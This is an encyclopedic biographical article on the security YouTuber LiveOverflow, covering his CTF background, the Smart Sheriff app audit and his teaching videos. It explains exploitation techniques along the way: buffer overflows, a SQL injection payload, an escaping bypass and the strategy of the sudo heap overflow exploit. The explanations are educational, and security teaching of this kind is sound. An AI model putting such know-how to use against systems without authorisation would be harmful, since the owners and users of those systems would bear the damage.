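# LiveOverflow: from capture-the-flag player to security education YouTuber

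## Hacking competitions and first security work, 2011 to 2016

LiveOverflow is the YouTube channel and working name of Fabian Fäßler, a German penetration tester, whom clients pay to attack software and report its weaknesses. He came to security through hacking competitions while studying to be a software developer, and took paid testing work before he had finished his degrees. He began publishing videos in 2015, at first on attacks against compiled programs, then also on websites, and in 2023 on applications built on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating models behind chatbots. Because he made videos about techniques he had only recently learned, viewers can follow fairly closely how he moved from older kinds of software attack to newer ones.

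### Competitions, wargames and penetration tests

A capture the flag competition, or CTF, is a hacking contest. The organisers build programs with deliberate weaknesses and hide a secret string, the flag, in each. Players produce the flag to show that they have broken in. According to h4tum, the CTF club of the Technical University of Munich, the usual categories include binary exploitation, web application security and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). CTFs normally last 48 hours, according to pwn.college, a hacking course connected with Arizona State University. A wargame is a permanent set of practice challenges that a player solves alone and at any pace. On Smash the Stack, a network of wargames that volunteers run and pay for, players connect to a remote machine and choose a game by difficulty, such as Blowfish for beginners or Blackbox for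 advanced players.

In either setting the player writes an exploit, which is input or code that uses a software flaw to produce an effect the attacker wants. Many flaws do no more than crash a program, and getting from the crash to control of the machine can take days of work. A penetration test uses the same skills in an authorised attempt to break into a real system, and it ends with a report to the owner instead of a flag.

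Binary exploitation means attacking compiled programs, those already translated into processor instructions, usually by corrupting their memory. Suppose a program reserves room for a 64-character name but never checks the length. An attacker who supplies 200 characters overwrites the adjacent memory, which may include data that determines which instruction the program runs next. The hacker group CCC Darmstadt explains to beginners that the aim in a competition is typically to take over the running program, get a shell (a command line on the machine) and read the file that contains the flag.

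Web hacking rarely involves memory. The program runs on somebody else's server, and the attacker sees only requests and responses. A typical flaw is a missing check, where the server returns a customer's record to anyone who asks for it by number. Another is a page that includes a visitor's text without marking it as text, so that the next visitor's browser runs it as code. Memory exploitation requires assembly language and an understanding of memory layout, while web hacking requires knowledge of browsers, protocols and the habits of hurried developers. Fäßler did both, for different reasons, though being good at one doesn't guarantee being good at the other.

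### From student developer to tester

Fäßler had always been interested in security but became serious about it after discovering CTFs in 2011, according to his speaker biography for Aranguren's *Smart Sheriff, Dumb Idea* (2016). He gave this talk with his colleague Abraham Aranguren on 28 October 2016 at BruCON, a Belgian security conference. According to the biography, he had taken a bachelor's degree in collaboration with IBM and was studying for a master's at the Technical University of Berlin. Hextree, the training company where he now teaches, lists the master's as complete. The biography also lists two wins in the German Cyber Security Challenge, the OSCP, a certificate for penetration testers, and a job as a senior penetration tester for Cure53, a German firm that audits software. Sanna's *DeepSec2016 Talk* (2016) ran nearly the same text a week later for the Vienna conference DeepSec.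 Speakers usually supply these biographies themselves, so it is reasonable to read this one as his own account, though it is publicity and partly joking.

About six years into the channel, he described his motivation and paid work in an interview with Robert Vamosi on the podcast *The Hacker Mind*. He said he spent his bachelor's years aiming to become a developer, with security as a strong side interest. Wargames and CTFs made it possible for him to learn security. He found tutorials on the basics but hardly anything more advanced, which frustrated him because he felt he could understand the material if somebody showed it to him.

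By the same account, he started working as a penetration tester in 2013 and continued as a freelancer through his master's degree. He tested web applications, audited code and did black-box tests, in which the tester starts without inside information. He got the job through someone he had first seen speak at a conference, and he told Vamosi that finding work depends mostly on knowing people, despite the industry's talk of merit. He did not name the firm, so it is unclear whether the 2013 job was with Cure53. His name is on a Cure53 report by July 2015.

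Neither version of the biography gives the years of his two wins or names a team he played for, so the wins could have come at any time between 2011 and October 2016. The BruCON version also mentions a blog called smrrd and the Twitter handle samuirai. According to the Cyber Security Challenge Germany flyer *Es wird wieder gehackt* (2015), entrants that year had from 1 May to 3 August to solve twelve online challenges in web security, cryptography, reverse engineering, exploitation, forensics and other areas. Those who qualified went to a final in Berlin in mid-September. The best finalists could then join a national team and travel to Switzerland in October to compete against five other European countries. The economics ministry funded the German contest.

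The University of Bremen's *One of the Best Young Hackers in Germany is a Student* describes the final. School and university students worked in pairs for eight hours. In one task, they received a copy of a computer's disk and memory after a simulated attack on a company and had to reconstruct what had happened. Five winners, including students from Berlin, Karlsruhe and Constance, went on to Lucerne. The university names only its own student, so it is unclear whether Fäßler was among the five. Two wins in this kind of contest suggest breadth, since no single speciality covers twelve such challenges, but they show only how he compared with other students, not with working professionals.

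### The Smart Sheriff audit

The best public record of his professional work in these years is an audit of Smart Sheriff, a South Korean app that let parents block apps and content on a child's phone, see which apps the child used and for how long, and set the hours when the phone worked. MOIBA, an association of Korean mobile operators and phone manufacturers, made the app. The Korean telecommunications regulator supported Smart Sheriff and a companion app with a total of about 2.7 million US dollars in public money.

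In April 2015 a rule came into force that required operators to provide a way to block harmful content on minors' phones. *Are the Kids Alright?* (2015), by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, describes Smart Sheriff as one of several apps that could satisfy the rule, though a widely used one that the regulator promoted. The BruCON abstract therefore overstates the app's status when it calls it compulsory in an entire country. Citizen Lab estimated that Smart Sheriff had 100,000 to 500,000 users, while the talk put the figure at a "million kids".

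*Pentest-Report Smart Sheriff* (Heiderich, Fäßler and Aranguren, 2015) describes Cure53's test, which took three testers four days. Human rights activists had worried about the security of such a powerful app. The Open Technology Fund, a Washington organisation, initiated the test, but 7ASecurity, Aranguren's own company, later recalled in *Hacking government mandated apps* (2019) that Citizen Lab initiated it and the Fund paid. Nobody told MOIBA, and the test stretched the usual meaning of a penetration test because the owner of the servers had not authorised it. The testers had no source code, so they fetched the app from a Korean download site, decompiled it (turned the machine-readable package back into approximate source code) and read the result.

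The testers reported eighteen issues in Smart Sheriff and rated three of them critical. The worst took no special skill to exploit, because the server answered requests about an account without checking who sent them. An attacker needed only a phone number to get the account's four-digit password and the parent's phone number. With these, the attacker could log in as the parent, change what the child's phone was allowed to do, or attach the child to a different account. Other requests returned the child's date of birth or a list of installed apps. An attacker could also report invented phone use, which Heiderich and colleagues remark could get a child into trouble. To demonstrate the problem, the testers wrote a script that tried one phone number after another. In a few hours it collected several dozen records from real accounts, some of which the report shows with most of the digits blacked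 out.

The app scrambled phone numbers and passwords with XOR, an operation that combines each character with one byte of a key. Anyone who has the key can reverse this by applying it again. For example, the character 0 has the code 48. Combining it with the first byte of the key, 109, gives 93, a closing square bracket, and combining 93 with 109 gives 48 again. Every copy of the app contained the key, which begins with "moiba" when read as letters, skipping a zero byte. An attacker without the key could still have derived the part that mattered by combining one known phone number with its scrambled form in the same way.

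All of this travelled over HTTP, the unencrypted form of web traffic, so anyone who controlled the Wi-Fi network could read and alter it. On older versions of Android this led to the second critical flaw. The app opened a web page from MOIBA's server and gave scripts on that page a connection into the phone's own software. An attacker on the network could substitute a different page and run code on the phone. (The third critical rating covers the missing authentication in general, of which the password leak is the most serious instance.)

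Some of the lesser findings are almost textbook security flaws. The app allowed any address that contained the name of MOIBA's own server, so a child could open a blocked site by adding that name to the end of the address. A registration form put whatever the user typed back into the page, including any scripts. The app also copied its database to the phone's memory card, where other apps could read it.

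Citizen Lab had run a separate audit, and the two audits found 26 vulnerabilities in total. Citizen Lab notified MOIBA on 3 August 2015 and allowed at least 45 days before publication. Three days after the notice, MOIBA released a version that used HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, and it released another update on 25 August. Cure53 tested this second update in October, and the results appear in Citizen Lab's *The Kids are Still at Risk* (2015). The app now encrypted its connection but never verified the server's certificate, so an attacker could still pose as the server. A stronger cipher had replaced XOR, but every copy of the app still contained the same fixed key. Requests still needed no authentication. An attacker could still exploit seven of the ten problems that Citizen Lab had given high priority.

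By the end of October the app was gone from Google's store. Satter and Lee (2015) reported in *South Korea pulls plug on child monitoring app* that an official of the Korean regulator had confirmed the removal to the Associated Press and said existing users were being asked to switch to other programs. On 4 November MOIBA explained that phone companies now offered their own free filters and it wanted to avoid overlap. It did not mention security. Meanwhile, an app that Citizen Lab found to be functionally the same had appeared in the store under another name. MOIBA denied that the two were the same.

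Fäßler went to Citizen Lab to review more Korean apps. Citizen Lab's *Serious Vulnerabilities Discovered in South Korean Parental Apps* (2017), which covers the renamed app and a second one from MOIBA, quotes him and one other researcher. He argued that no software is completely secure, so what matters is whether developers have a process for fixing flaws quickly, and that these vendors "seemed to have no experience in this regard." By then the Korean government had proposed a bill to let parents opt out. The BruCON abstract had left open whether such research achieves nothing or starts a political discussion, and the outcome looks like some of each. The audits very probably hastened the app's withdrawal, despite what MOIBA said, but the same code was soon available again for free, and the bill had other causes, including privacy advocates' campaign against the mandate.

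### His skills when the channel began

When Cure53 tested Smart Sheriff, Fäßler had been running the channel anonymously for about four months, without telling his colleagues. The audit is limited evidence of his own skill at that point, because three people signed the report and it does not attribute findings to any one of them. The testers also planned to look for easy flaws, and the app was full of them; a plain text search of the decompiled code turned up the first critical one. Still, he had to work on Android code, a web server's interface and bad cryptography within four days, and the report gives the request, the response and an explanation for each attack so that a reader can repeat it.

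None of the eighteen findings is a memory-corruption flaw, which was normal for his paid work. He told Vamosi that this work was not necessarily related to binary exploitation. He considered himself still near the beginning in binary exploitation, the subject of the series he started in December 2015, and not a professional. In his view, he had got past a few obstacles in the basics and found them simpler than they looked.

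## The binary exploitation series and how he learned to teach on video

### From live streams to scripts

Fäßler got past those first obstacles partly by watching George Hotz solve CTF challenges in live streams. Hotz, an American hacker who goes by geohot, had unlocked the iPhone at 17. Fäßler told Vamosi that this was the first time he had really watched another professional work. Programmers share blog posts and finished code but rarely see each other write them, and at university he had mostly written his projects alone. After seeing Hotz read assembly code and write exploits in a terminal, Fäßler concluded that there was not much secret to it.

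Video lessons in hacking existed before that. The show Hak5 started in 2005, and Lena's *Reversing for Newbies*, a series from about 2006, showed in great detail how to crack Windows programs. Fäßler still wanted to make the videos he would have liked as a beginner.

He started the channel in March 2015 and at first copied Hotz's format, hence the "Live" in its name. He planned to let viewers watch him work on basic buffer overflows, attacks in which an overlong input spills into adjacent memory. He thought he was bad at it. "I realized I was not that entertaining," he told The Daily Swig, a security news site. He is not a native English speaker, and the problems were still too hard for him to solve while commenting on them and keeping a chat amused.

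In 2021 he went back to his earliest uploads, some of which he had hidden from the public list, and found three versions of a video on the same challenge. The first was recorded entirely live. He prepared a script for the second but still recorded it on the fly. For the third he wrote out the script, recorded the footage and edited it, and he kept using that method. He estimates that he needed several dozen videos to learn, maybe a hundred, though many took little effort because he just switched on the camera and talked, or cut one long recording into episodes. Nobody had taught him to edit. He recommends that other technical people learn simple skills, such as cutting dead time and zooming in on the window in use, because text is unreadable in a recording of a whole large monitor.

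The script solved his problem with live performance, but it also removed much of what he had admired in Hotz. A scripted video normally leaves out the wrong guesses and pauses of a stream and goes straight to the answer, so the viewer never sees how anyone could have arrived at it. He returned to this problem years later with the sudo series.

### The order of the series

Fäßler began the series in December 2015 expecting to give complete beginners some real experience very quickly, but it turned into years of work. He numbered the videos in hexadecimal, the base-16 notation programmers use for memory addresses, so "bin 0x0E" is number 14.

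The series starts with Linux, programming and assembly language, which Hextree now offers as a separate introductory course. It then moves on to buffer overflows in small 32-bit programs without modern protection. In *First Exploit! Buffer Overflow with Shellcode* (number 0x0E, 3 February 2016), Fäßler attacks an exercise in which a working exploit gives the attacker full control of the machine. When a program calls a function, it saves the address at which it should continue afterwards. The exploit overruns a buffer to replace that saved address with the address of shellcode, a few machine instructions that the attacker has put into the same input and that open a shell. Since the exact address is hard to predict, he puts a run of instructions that do nothing in front of the shellcode, so that a jump to anywhere in the run still reaches it.

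The comments under the video give some idea of where learners get stuck. One viewer spent an hour on an exploit that worked in the debugger (a tool for pausing a program and inspecting its memory) but failed outside it. Another noticed that Fäßler adds decimal 30 to an address, and got past an "illegal instruction" error by adding hexadecimal 30, which is 48. A third had struggled for weeks with a command that only needed brackets. Comments are weak evidence of how well a lesson works because people who give up seldom leave them, though one viewer wrote that the video had put them off learning about computers.

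The later overflow videos cover the defences that stop this simple attack. One defence prevents the processor from running instructions stored in a program's data memory. An attacker can get around this with ret2libc, which sends the program to a function already present in the standard C library, so no new code is needed. Return-oriented programming extends the idea by running many short pieces of existing code in sequence. Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) changes the program's memory addresses each time it starts, so an address stolen from an earlier run is useless. A stack cookie is a random value between the buffers and the saved address. The program checks the cookie before it returns from the function and aborts if it has changed.

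To get past the last two, an attacker needs a way to read memory as well as overwrite it, and a format string flaw can provide one. C programs print text using a template, in which markers such as %x mean "insert the next value here". If a programmer passes the user's text as the template, a user can type a row of these markers and the program will print the contents of memory, which may include an address or the cookie. The user can also write to memory with a different marker.

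The series also covers the heap, the region from which a program requests blocks of memory while it runs. Heap blocks usually have no saved return address next to them, so the attacker has to find another object nearby that is worth overwriting, or arrange for one to be there.

### An overflow of one byte

For most of the series, Fäßler used Protostar, a set of deliberately vulnerable programs. Exploit Education's *Stack Zero* gives the source code of the first exercise, stack0. In *Buffer overflow on a modern system impossible?*, number 0x21 (33) of the series, Fäßler compiled stack0 on a then-current version of Ubuntu to see whether the buffer overflow still worked.

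The program has a variable named "modified" and a 64-byte buffer. It sets the variable to zero, reads a line of input into the buffer and then tests the variable. If the variable is still zero, the program prints "Try again?", and otherwise it prints a congratulatory message. The code never assigns the variable anything but zero, so a reader going only by the source would expect the second message never to appear.

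In the compiled program, however, the variable begins exactly where the buffer ends. The disassembly in a solver's walkthrough, also titled *Stack Zero*, shows the buffer starting 28 bytes above a reference point in memory and the variable starting 92 bytes above it. The difference is 64 bytes, the length of the buffer. Counting from the start of the buffer, the buffer occupies bytes 1 to 64 and the variable, a four-byte integer, occupies bytes 65 to 68.

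If someone types a row of the letter "a", each letter is stored as its code, 97. The input function then adds a zero byte after the last character to mark the end of the text, because C keeps no separate record of its length.

| Letters typed | Byte 64 | Byte 65 | Byte 66 | Byte 67 | Byte 68 | Value of "modified" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 0 (end mark) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 64 | 97 | 0 (end mark) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
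| 65 | 97 | 97 | 0 (end mark) | 0 | 0 | 97 |
| 66 | 97 | 97 | 97 | 0 (end mark) | 0 | 24,929 |

With 64 letters the overflow has in fact already happened. The end mark falls outside the buffer, on the first byte of the variable, but it writes a zero over a zero and nobody can tell. The 65th letter puts 97 there instead. This type of processor stores the lowest-value byte of a number first, so the variable is now 97, the test succeeds and the program congratulates the attacker. (A 66th letter adds 97 times 256.)

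The program does not detect this because it never compares the length of the input with the size of the buffer. The input function, gets, receives only the address at which to start writing. WhisperLab's *pwnable.kr (bof) Buffer Overflow* explains that gets offers no way to set a maximum, so it keeps writing until the line ends. The operating system does not block the write either, because it controls access to memory in large blocks, and both the buffer and the variable are in an area the program may write to. The final test reads only four bytes, which do not show whether an assignment or a stray letter put them there.

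On a current Ubuntu the result is normally different. The compiler adds a stack cookie by default and places buffers right below it, with simple variables below the buffers. A long input then overwrites the cookie, and the program aborts. The bug is still there but is harder to exploit, which is why the series needed so many more videos after the first exploit.

### Rediscovering the sudo flaw

On 26 January 2021 the security company Qualys published a flaw in sudo, the standard Linux tool for running a command with another user's rights, usually those of root, the administrator account with full rights. According to Qualys' *CVE-2021-3156* (2021), named after the flaw's number in the public register, any ordinary user could become root on a machine with sudo's default settings. The flaw was another buffer overflow, this time on the heap. Edge (2021), writing for the Linux news site LWN,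 called it "bog-standard" and traced it to a version from August 2011.

The error is in how sudo handles escaping, which means marking special characters in input so that a program treats them as data. An early part of sudo puts a backslash in front of special characters in a command. A later part adds up the lengths of the command's arguments, reserves that much memory, and copies the arguments there without the extra backslashes. When it reaches a backslash followed by anything except white space, it skips the backslash and copies the next character.

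If an argument consists of A, B and a single backslash, the end mark comes right after the backslash in memory. The copying loop copies A and B, skips the backslash, and copies the end mark as if it were an ordinary character. Because the loop has missed its signal to stop, it goes on to copy the neighbouring text, which sudo didn't count when it reserved memory for the copy. The environment variables are stored after the last argument, and the user can set them freely, so the attacker decides what is written past the end of the reserved block.

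None of this should be possible, because the early part would have escaped the backslash with a second one. But when users ran the same program under its second name, sudoedit, which is for editing files, and added the option -s, it skipped the escaping but still did the unescaping.

Fäßler treated the announcement as an exercise. He told Vamosi that he set out to rediscover the flaw himself and deliberately limited what he looked up, knowing that "I can always cheat" if he got stuck. He kept notes and saved his code, and only then wrote scripts in which he plays somebody who discovers the flaw, analyses it and exploits it. He had heard this called discovery fiction, a made-up but plausible story of how someone could have found a known result. He believed that no such educational series existed yet. The research took him two weeks, according to his description of the summary video *How SUDO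 on Linux was HACKED!*, and the series took far longer. He planned roughly eleven episodes, but a copy of its code repository, *CVE-2021-3156*, lists fourteen, with more promised.

The first episode is about why someone would pick sudo as a target. The next few are about fuzzing, in which a tool runs a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs and records the crashes. The fuzzer he used, AFL, normally supplies input as a file, but sudo's flaw is in how it handles command-line arguments, so he had to adapt the setup. He also had to account for sudo running with root's rights no matter who starts it, and to make the fuzzer try the name sudoedit as well as sudo. One whole episode is about troubleshooting.

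Once he has a crash, he cuts the input down to the smallest one that still causes it. He then rebuilds sudo with AddressSanitizer, a compiler feature that stops a program at an out-of-bounds write and would have stopped stack0 too. Finally, he reads the source code to see why the write happens and under what conditions.

The listed episodes from the ninth on cover turning the crash into root access. Fäßler writes a tool to find function pointers on the heap, which are stored addresses of code that the program will later run. He tries many combinations of environment variables to change the order of the heap blocks, hoping that something useful will end up behind the overflowing one. He also writes an extension for the debugger. The thirteenth episode is titled "Can We Find a New Exploit Strategy?", which suggests that the function pointers had not been enough. The fourteenth covers the Name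 Service Switch, the part of Linux that loads small libraries to look up users and similar records. An attacker who overwrites the stored name of such a library can make sudo load a different one with root's rights, without having to guess an address that ASLR has moved.

Fäßler's series covers decisions that two other accounts of the same sudo flaw leave out. *Lab Walkthrough* (2022), from the training company INE, is accurate and takes eight steps. The learner checks the version of sudo, looks up the flaw, crashes the program with one command, compiles an exploit that somebody else wrote and reads the flag as root. A learner who finishes it knows that the flaw is real and how to trigger it, but not how to get a fuzzer running on a program poorly suited to fuzzing, or what to do when a promising idea about the heap fails. Qualys' own analysis covered the flaw thoroughly but, as Roldan points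 out in *Sudo heap overflow*, left out how the company had found it. For each episode of Fäßler's series, the repository also has the files to build an isolated vulnerable system, so viewers can start at the stage that interests them and try it before watching the answer.

The story is largely fictional, however. Fäßler asked the Qualys researchers how they had found the bug, and INE reproduces their reply from his article. They were reading the code, without using a fuzzer, when they noticed that the copying loop could run past the end of an argument. They realised that the escaping should prevent this, and looked for a way around it until they found sudoedit. They already knew the Name Service Switch from an earlier project, which gave them an advantage in writing the exploit that a newcomer cannot copy. Fäßler mentions this in his summary video. The video's description also links to a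 blog post on fuzzing sudo by another researcher, milek7, so Fäßler was not the only one to try that approach.

A more serious limit is that Fäßler knew there was something to find. When a fuzzer reports nothing for two days, the setup may be bad or the program may be sound, and a researcher normally has to decide which without help. Fäßler could keep repairing his setup because he knew that the crash existed. Even the flaw's nickname, Baron Samedit, is a pun on sudoedit, which reveals the name under which sudo has to run. Limiting what he looked up couldn't remove these hints. Edge thought the bug looked like one that code inspection or fuzzing might have caught earlier, yet it stayed in a security tool with public source code for more than nine years. Two weeks is a poor guide to how long the discovery would take somebody who starts with no hint. Most searches probably end with the researcher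 giving up on the target, and viewers can't learn from the series when to do that.

CTF players are used to this advantage, since the organisers guarantee that every challenge has a solution. It also matters less in the second half of the series. Fäßler knew that root access was possible because Qualys had a working exploit, but he still had to choose among strategies and abandon those that failed. Viewers can learn a good deal from watching him do this.

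## Web hacking videos and the growth of the channel

Fäßler's web videos are closer to his paid work than his binary exploitation series is, and anyone who uses a browser has already encountered their subject.

### One address, two hosts

Fäßler told The Daily Swig that he was proudest of the technical videos that show people something they may not have realised. His example was a video on how complex a URL, or web address, is. This is very probably *How FRCKN Hard Is It to Understand a URL* (2018), which he begins by going through the written standard. The standard's grammar allows a username and password, followed by an @ sign, after the scheme (such as https) and two slashes. Then comes the host, which is the machine to contact, and then a path that starts with a slash. In `bank.example@attacker.example/login` the host is therefore attacker.example, and bank.example is only a username.

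That seems easy enough to program, so he turns to a flaw in Chrome on the iPhone that Tomasz Bojarski reported in May 2018. Browsers normally stop a script on one site from reading a visitor's data on another, since otherwise any page could read the mail of a visitor who happened to be logged in. Bojarski used a browser function that changes the displayed address without loading a new page. With it, a script on his own site could produce an address of this form:

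`attacker.example/..;@mail.example/`

By the grammar, the host ends at the first slash. The host is attacker.example, and the @ is just another character in the path. The first part of the browser to process the address got this right. It then handed the address on as text to a second part, which deals with network traffic and parsed the text again. The second part took everything before the @ for a username and password, and it contacted mail.example. The script still came from the attacker, but it now had the access of a script from the mail site. (This diagnosis is from a Chromium developer, who only suspected that the second parsing was to blame.)

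Apple required every browser on the iPhone to use its own engine, WebKit, so the mistake was Apple's. Google's developers could only work around it, so they made Chrome crash whenever the username or password in a new address contained the previous host. The workaround crashed too many harmless pages, and they decided to switch it off. Google still paid Bojarski 7,500 dollars. Fäßler wonders in the video whether Bojarski sent the report to Google by accident or was "super smart", because Apple would have paid him nothing.

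Fäßler calls this class of flaw "apocalyptically bad". Rapid7's *Google Chrome Vulnerability* (2019), an entry in a security company's database, rates the flaw's severity at only 4 and lists no threat to confidential data. The developer's test doesn't show which assessment is right, because the file it fetched from another site was public. But Bojarski reported that his script could send unrestricted requests, and the size of the reward fits Fäßler's assessment better than the database's.

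Similar mismatches are common on servers, where one component checks that an address is safe and a second fetches it, but each reads a different host from the address. Fäßler takes his best example from a talk by the researcher Orange Tsai, in which three Python libraries are given the same address and each contacts a different machine. He then asks viewers which reading follows the standard, but doesn't give the answer.

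### Burger orders and database queries

In an injection attack, a program takes text supplied as data and interprets it as instructions. The Rutgers lecture notes *Command Injection* compare this with the memory attacks of the binary exploitation series. An attacker who injects text to change which command a program runs can gain much the same control as one who corrupts memory to change which code runs.

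Fäßler has explained injection with a burger order. Florida State University's *Top Vulns & Where to Start* (2018), slides for a student meeting, has a similar story in more detail. A customer who usually orders a country burger online, with a comment about onions, switches to a smoked burger and forgets to delete the comment. The receipt prints the comment under the order with no separator, so the kitchen reads it as a second item and makes two burgers, one of them free. The students' remedy is to print a line between the order and the comment.

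The line only helps if customers can't draw one themselves. A customer could type a row of dashes into the comment, followed by the name of another burger, and the cook would be as confused as before. The restaurant would also have to mark any dashes in the comment as the customer's own, which is called escaping. In *Injection vulnerabilities*, Marques quotes a standard definition of injection that amounts to a lack of escaping: the software fails to neutralise special elements in outside input before another component interprets them.

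(The slides go on to call burger injection identical to a long list of real vulnerabilities, which goes too far. The list includes cross-site request forgery, where a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site, and no text needs to break out of its place for that.)

For a database, the special element is often a quotation mark. Suppose a shop's program looks up customers by name. It takes whatever the user typed, puts a single quotation mark on each side, and adds the result to a query in SQL, the usual database language.

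| Name typed | End of the query | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brien | `WHERE name = 'Brien'` | Brien's record |
| O'Brien | `WHERE name = 'O'Brien'` | An error |
| x' OR '1'='1 | `WHERE name = 'x' OR '1'='1'` | Every customer's record |
| x' OR '1'='1, escaped | `WHERE name = 'x'' OR ''1''=''1'` | No record, unless a customer has this name |

The apostrophe in O'Brien accidentally ends the string after the O, and the database can't parse the remaining letters. The attacker in the third row deliberately ends the string after the x and adds a condition, that 1 equals 1. This is true for every record, so the database returns them all.

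In the last row, the program has doubled each quotation mark from the user. When an SQL database reads a quotation mark inside a string, it checks the next character. If that is also a quotation mark, the pair represents one mark in the data and the string continues. Otherwise, the string ends. With every mark doubled, nothing the user types can end the string, so the database searches for the whole attack as if it were a name. The program doesn't have to check whether the user is hostile or interpret the text, and names like O'Brien work again.

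Escaping fails if the program and the database follow different rules. By default, MySQL, a widely used database, also lets a backslash escape a quotation mark. If the program only doubles quotation marks, an attacker can type a backslash and then a quotation mark. The database reads the backslash and the first mark as an escaped quotation mark, so the second mark, which the program added for safety, ends the string. Bojarski's flaw also arose because two components interpreted the same characters by different rules.

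Programmers also forget that stored text can be dangerous. In *Discussion 7* (2020), an exercise from the computer security course CS 161, a shopper adds an item whose name is toilet paper followed by a quotation mark and a command to insert more goods. When she opens her cart, the shop builds another query from the item's name, this time without protection, so the command can run. A program therefore has to escape text every time it builds a query, even text from its own database. Many programmers avoid the need for escaping by sending the query and the values to the database separately, so that the values never become part of the command.

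### The name of cross-site scripting

Cross-site scripting, or XSS, is the injection of a script into a web page. Smart Sheriff's registration form allowed this. Escaping works against XSS too, because a browser reads `<` as the start of a tag but displays `&lt;` as a bracket in the text.

Fäßler made a video series about the origins of these attacks. Hextree now offers it free as *The History of Cross-Site Scripting (XSS)*. Viewers learn web security through the history of browsers and their first vulnerabilities, including why XSS has its odd name. The series follows the real history, unlike the sudo series.

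The name "cross-site scripting" no longer describes the attack. According to Microsoft's *Happy 10th birthday Cross-Site Scripting!* (2009), a few of the company's security engineers collected suggestions on 16 January 2000, including "Synthesized Scripting" and "Fraudulent Scripting", and agreed on the present name the next day. Grossman (2006), a web security specialist, recalls that someone on a mailing list later proposed the abbreviation XSS to avoid confusion with CSS, the style sheets that control a page's appearance. By Grossman's account, the term at first meant reading data across domains, which is the sense that fits Bojarski's flaw, and only gradually came to cover any page that displays a user's script.

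### The audience and the Raspberry Pi video

When Fäßler started the channel, he guessed that perhaps 10,000 people in the world would be interested in such topics. He told Vamosi that he had based the guess on the German hacking scene. He later found large followings in countries he had never thought about, such as Indonesia, Morocco and Egypt.

The Daily Swig reported that the channel had more than 300,000 subscribers in an undated interview, probably from 2019, since it places a video of November 2018 late in the previous year. By 2021 the channel had more than 600,000. An undated Hextree page lists 850,000 subscribers and 44 million views. Those figures may well be from about August 2024, when the company was offering the early access that the page still advertises. If so, the channel added 300,000 subscribers in roughly two years and the next 250,000 in about three.

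Fäßler's channel was one of many hacking channels that started in the mid-2010s. For *YouTube Security Scene*, an essay in the hacker magazine Phrack (LiveOverflow, 2021), he went through the hacking channels he had collected over the years and counted them by the date of their first relevant video. About six started in 2014, fifteen in 2015 and nearly thirty in 2017. Most posted a handful of videos and stopped. Fäßler kept to a regular schedule for years, and he thought only John Hammond had done so for as long. When he started, people often told him that text was better than video and that nobody would watch.

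Fäßler described his technical videos to The Daily Swig as "quite dry and boring", suitable for a university student or a professional, and said that he made more entertaining ones to draw in new people. The entertaining ones had far more viewers. One of them, about a Raspberry Pi from a college library, had millions of views and still brought in about half of the channel's monthly views at the time of the interview. It fell outside the channel's three main subjects, which were binary exploitation, CTF challenges and web security.

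Students at the University of California San Diego found several small computers, Raspberry Pi Zeros with Wi-Fi adapters, hidden behind bins and vending machines. They asked on Reddit what the devices were for, and people speculated that a hacker was collecting private data, according to *Pelajar temui gajet mencurigakan di perpustakaan dan syak hacker menghidu data* (2018) from the Malaysian technology site SoyaCincau. Fäßler saw the thread, offered to help, and guided the students over Skype through reading a device's memory card. Hackaday's *Non-Nefarious Raspberry Pi Only Looks Like a Hack* (2018) is positive about the result but counts putting the unknown card into a student's own computer among the "questionable practices".

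In the comments, Hackaday's readers revealed that the devices belonged to a service called Waitz, which estimated how full the library was by picking up identifiers that phones send out over Wi-Fi. A commenter on OSnews added that the library had confirmed this. The students were right that the devices were collecting something from nearby phones, but wrong to suspect a hacker.

Some of those readers disliked the video. One complained that it spends ten minutes on getting a computer to open the card's file system, another compared it to clickbait, and a third pointed out that the investigators finally got their answer by searching the web for the names of the program and the university. In *Reverse Engineering Strange Devices Found in a Library*, Branwyn (2018) found the whole process fascinating and praised Fäßler for making difficult material understandable to both amateurs and engineers.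 Both reactions seem fair. A single web search could have answered the question, but beginners get to see two people struggle with the wrong tool, as they might in one of Hotz's streams.

### Anonymity, money and YouTube's rules

This audience made Fäßler a public figure, which he had tried to avoid. He writes in the Phrack essay that being "faceless anonymous" was important to him at first. He had grown up in hackerspaces and at conferences, where he felt that people had to present their own technical work before they could call themselves professionals. He told Vamosi that he cringes a little when people say they are his fans, because he would rather they were fans of the videos. He also said that he finds it weird to call himself an influencer, though he concedes that the word fits. He is somewhat uncomfortable that hacking communities, which used to form around topics, now form around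 personalities.

He partly changed his mind about publicity. He remembers sitting alone in his room trying to understand an article, and he wants recommendation algorithms to show his videos to people in that position now. He came to think that reaching them mattered more than keeping the knowledge in obscure places.

In 2021 penetration testing was still his main priority, because YouTube did not pay enough. He had made a handful of sponsored videos, mostly for Google, which paid him to explain vulnerabilities in its products. In the Phrack essay he calls this an amazing development in a community that used to be afraid of lawsuits, and cites the video *Hacking into Google's Network for $133337*. He told Vamosi that it was clever advertising and that he hoped more companies would stop being ashamed of their flaws. The sponsored videos give viewers real technical detail, but a sponsor is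 likely to pick flaws that it has already fixed and that show its security team in a good light.

YouTube restricts videos that show how to steal credentials or compromise personal data, and several creators of hacking videos lost videos or whole channels. Fäßler had no such trouble, which he attributed to his titles and to covering general techniques rather than attacking real-life examples. He writes that nearly all the removals were clear mistakes, which YouTube reversed. But unlike many of his peers, he doesn't regard a ban on step-by-step phishing guides as censorship, because the skill behind a phishing page is basic web development, which a beginner could learn instead.

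### Repackaging other people's research

Fäßler himself makes the main criticism of the channel. He told Vamosi that he turns known exploitation techniques into videos, and that he doesn't feel he has shown much research or advanced the field. Viewers may still take him for one of the greatest hackers alive. He says everyone understands that a journalist is separate from the story, but a YouTuber can easily look like the source of the knowledge. Making such videos is also an easy way to grow a channel, since anyone can adapt existing written tutorials. He is annoyed by people who pose as experts after reading the first search result.

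Part of his answer is that creators should cite their sources, as academics and journalists do. He says he tries to, though probably not perfectly. He does so in the URL video, where he names Bojarski, quotes the developers who traced the bug, and tells viewers that Orange Tsai's work is better than his own example. Credit is easily lost in teaching material. The Florida slides, for example, give no source for the burger story, so it is unclear whether the students took it from Fäßler, he took it from someone else, or both came up with it independently.

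He also defends explanation as work in its own right. Scientists have universities as well as papers to pass on their results, but he argues in the Phrack essay that hackers have had only papers. When he finally understood return-oriented programming, he concluded that the technique was easy and that the existing material explained it badly. When he then tried to teach it, he discovered that he hadn't properly understood it himself.

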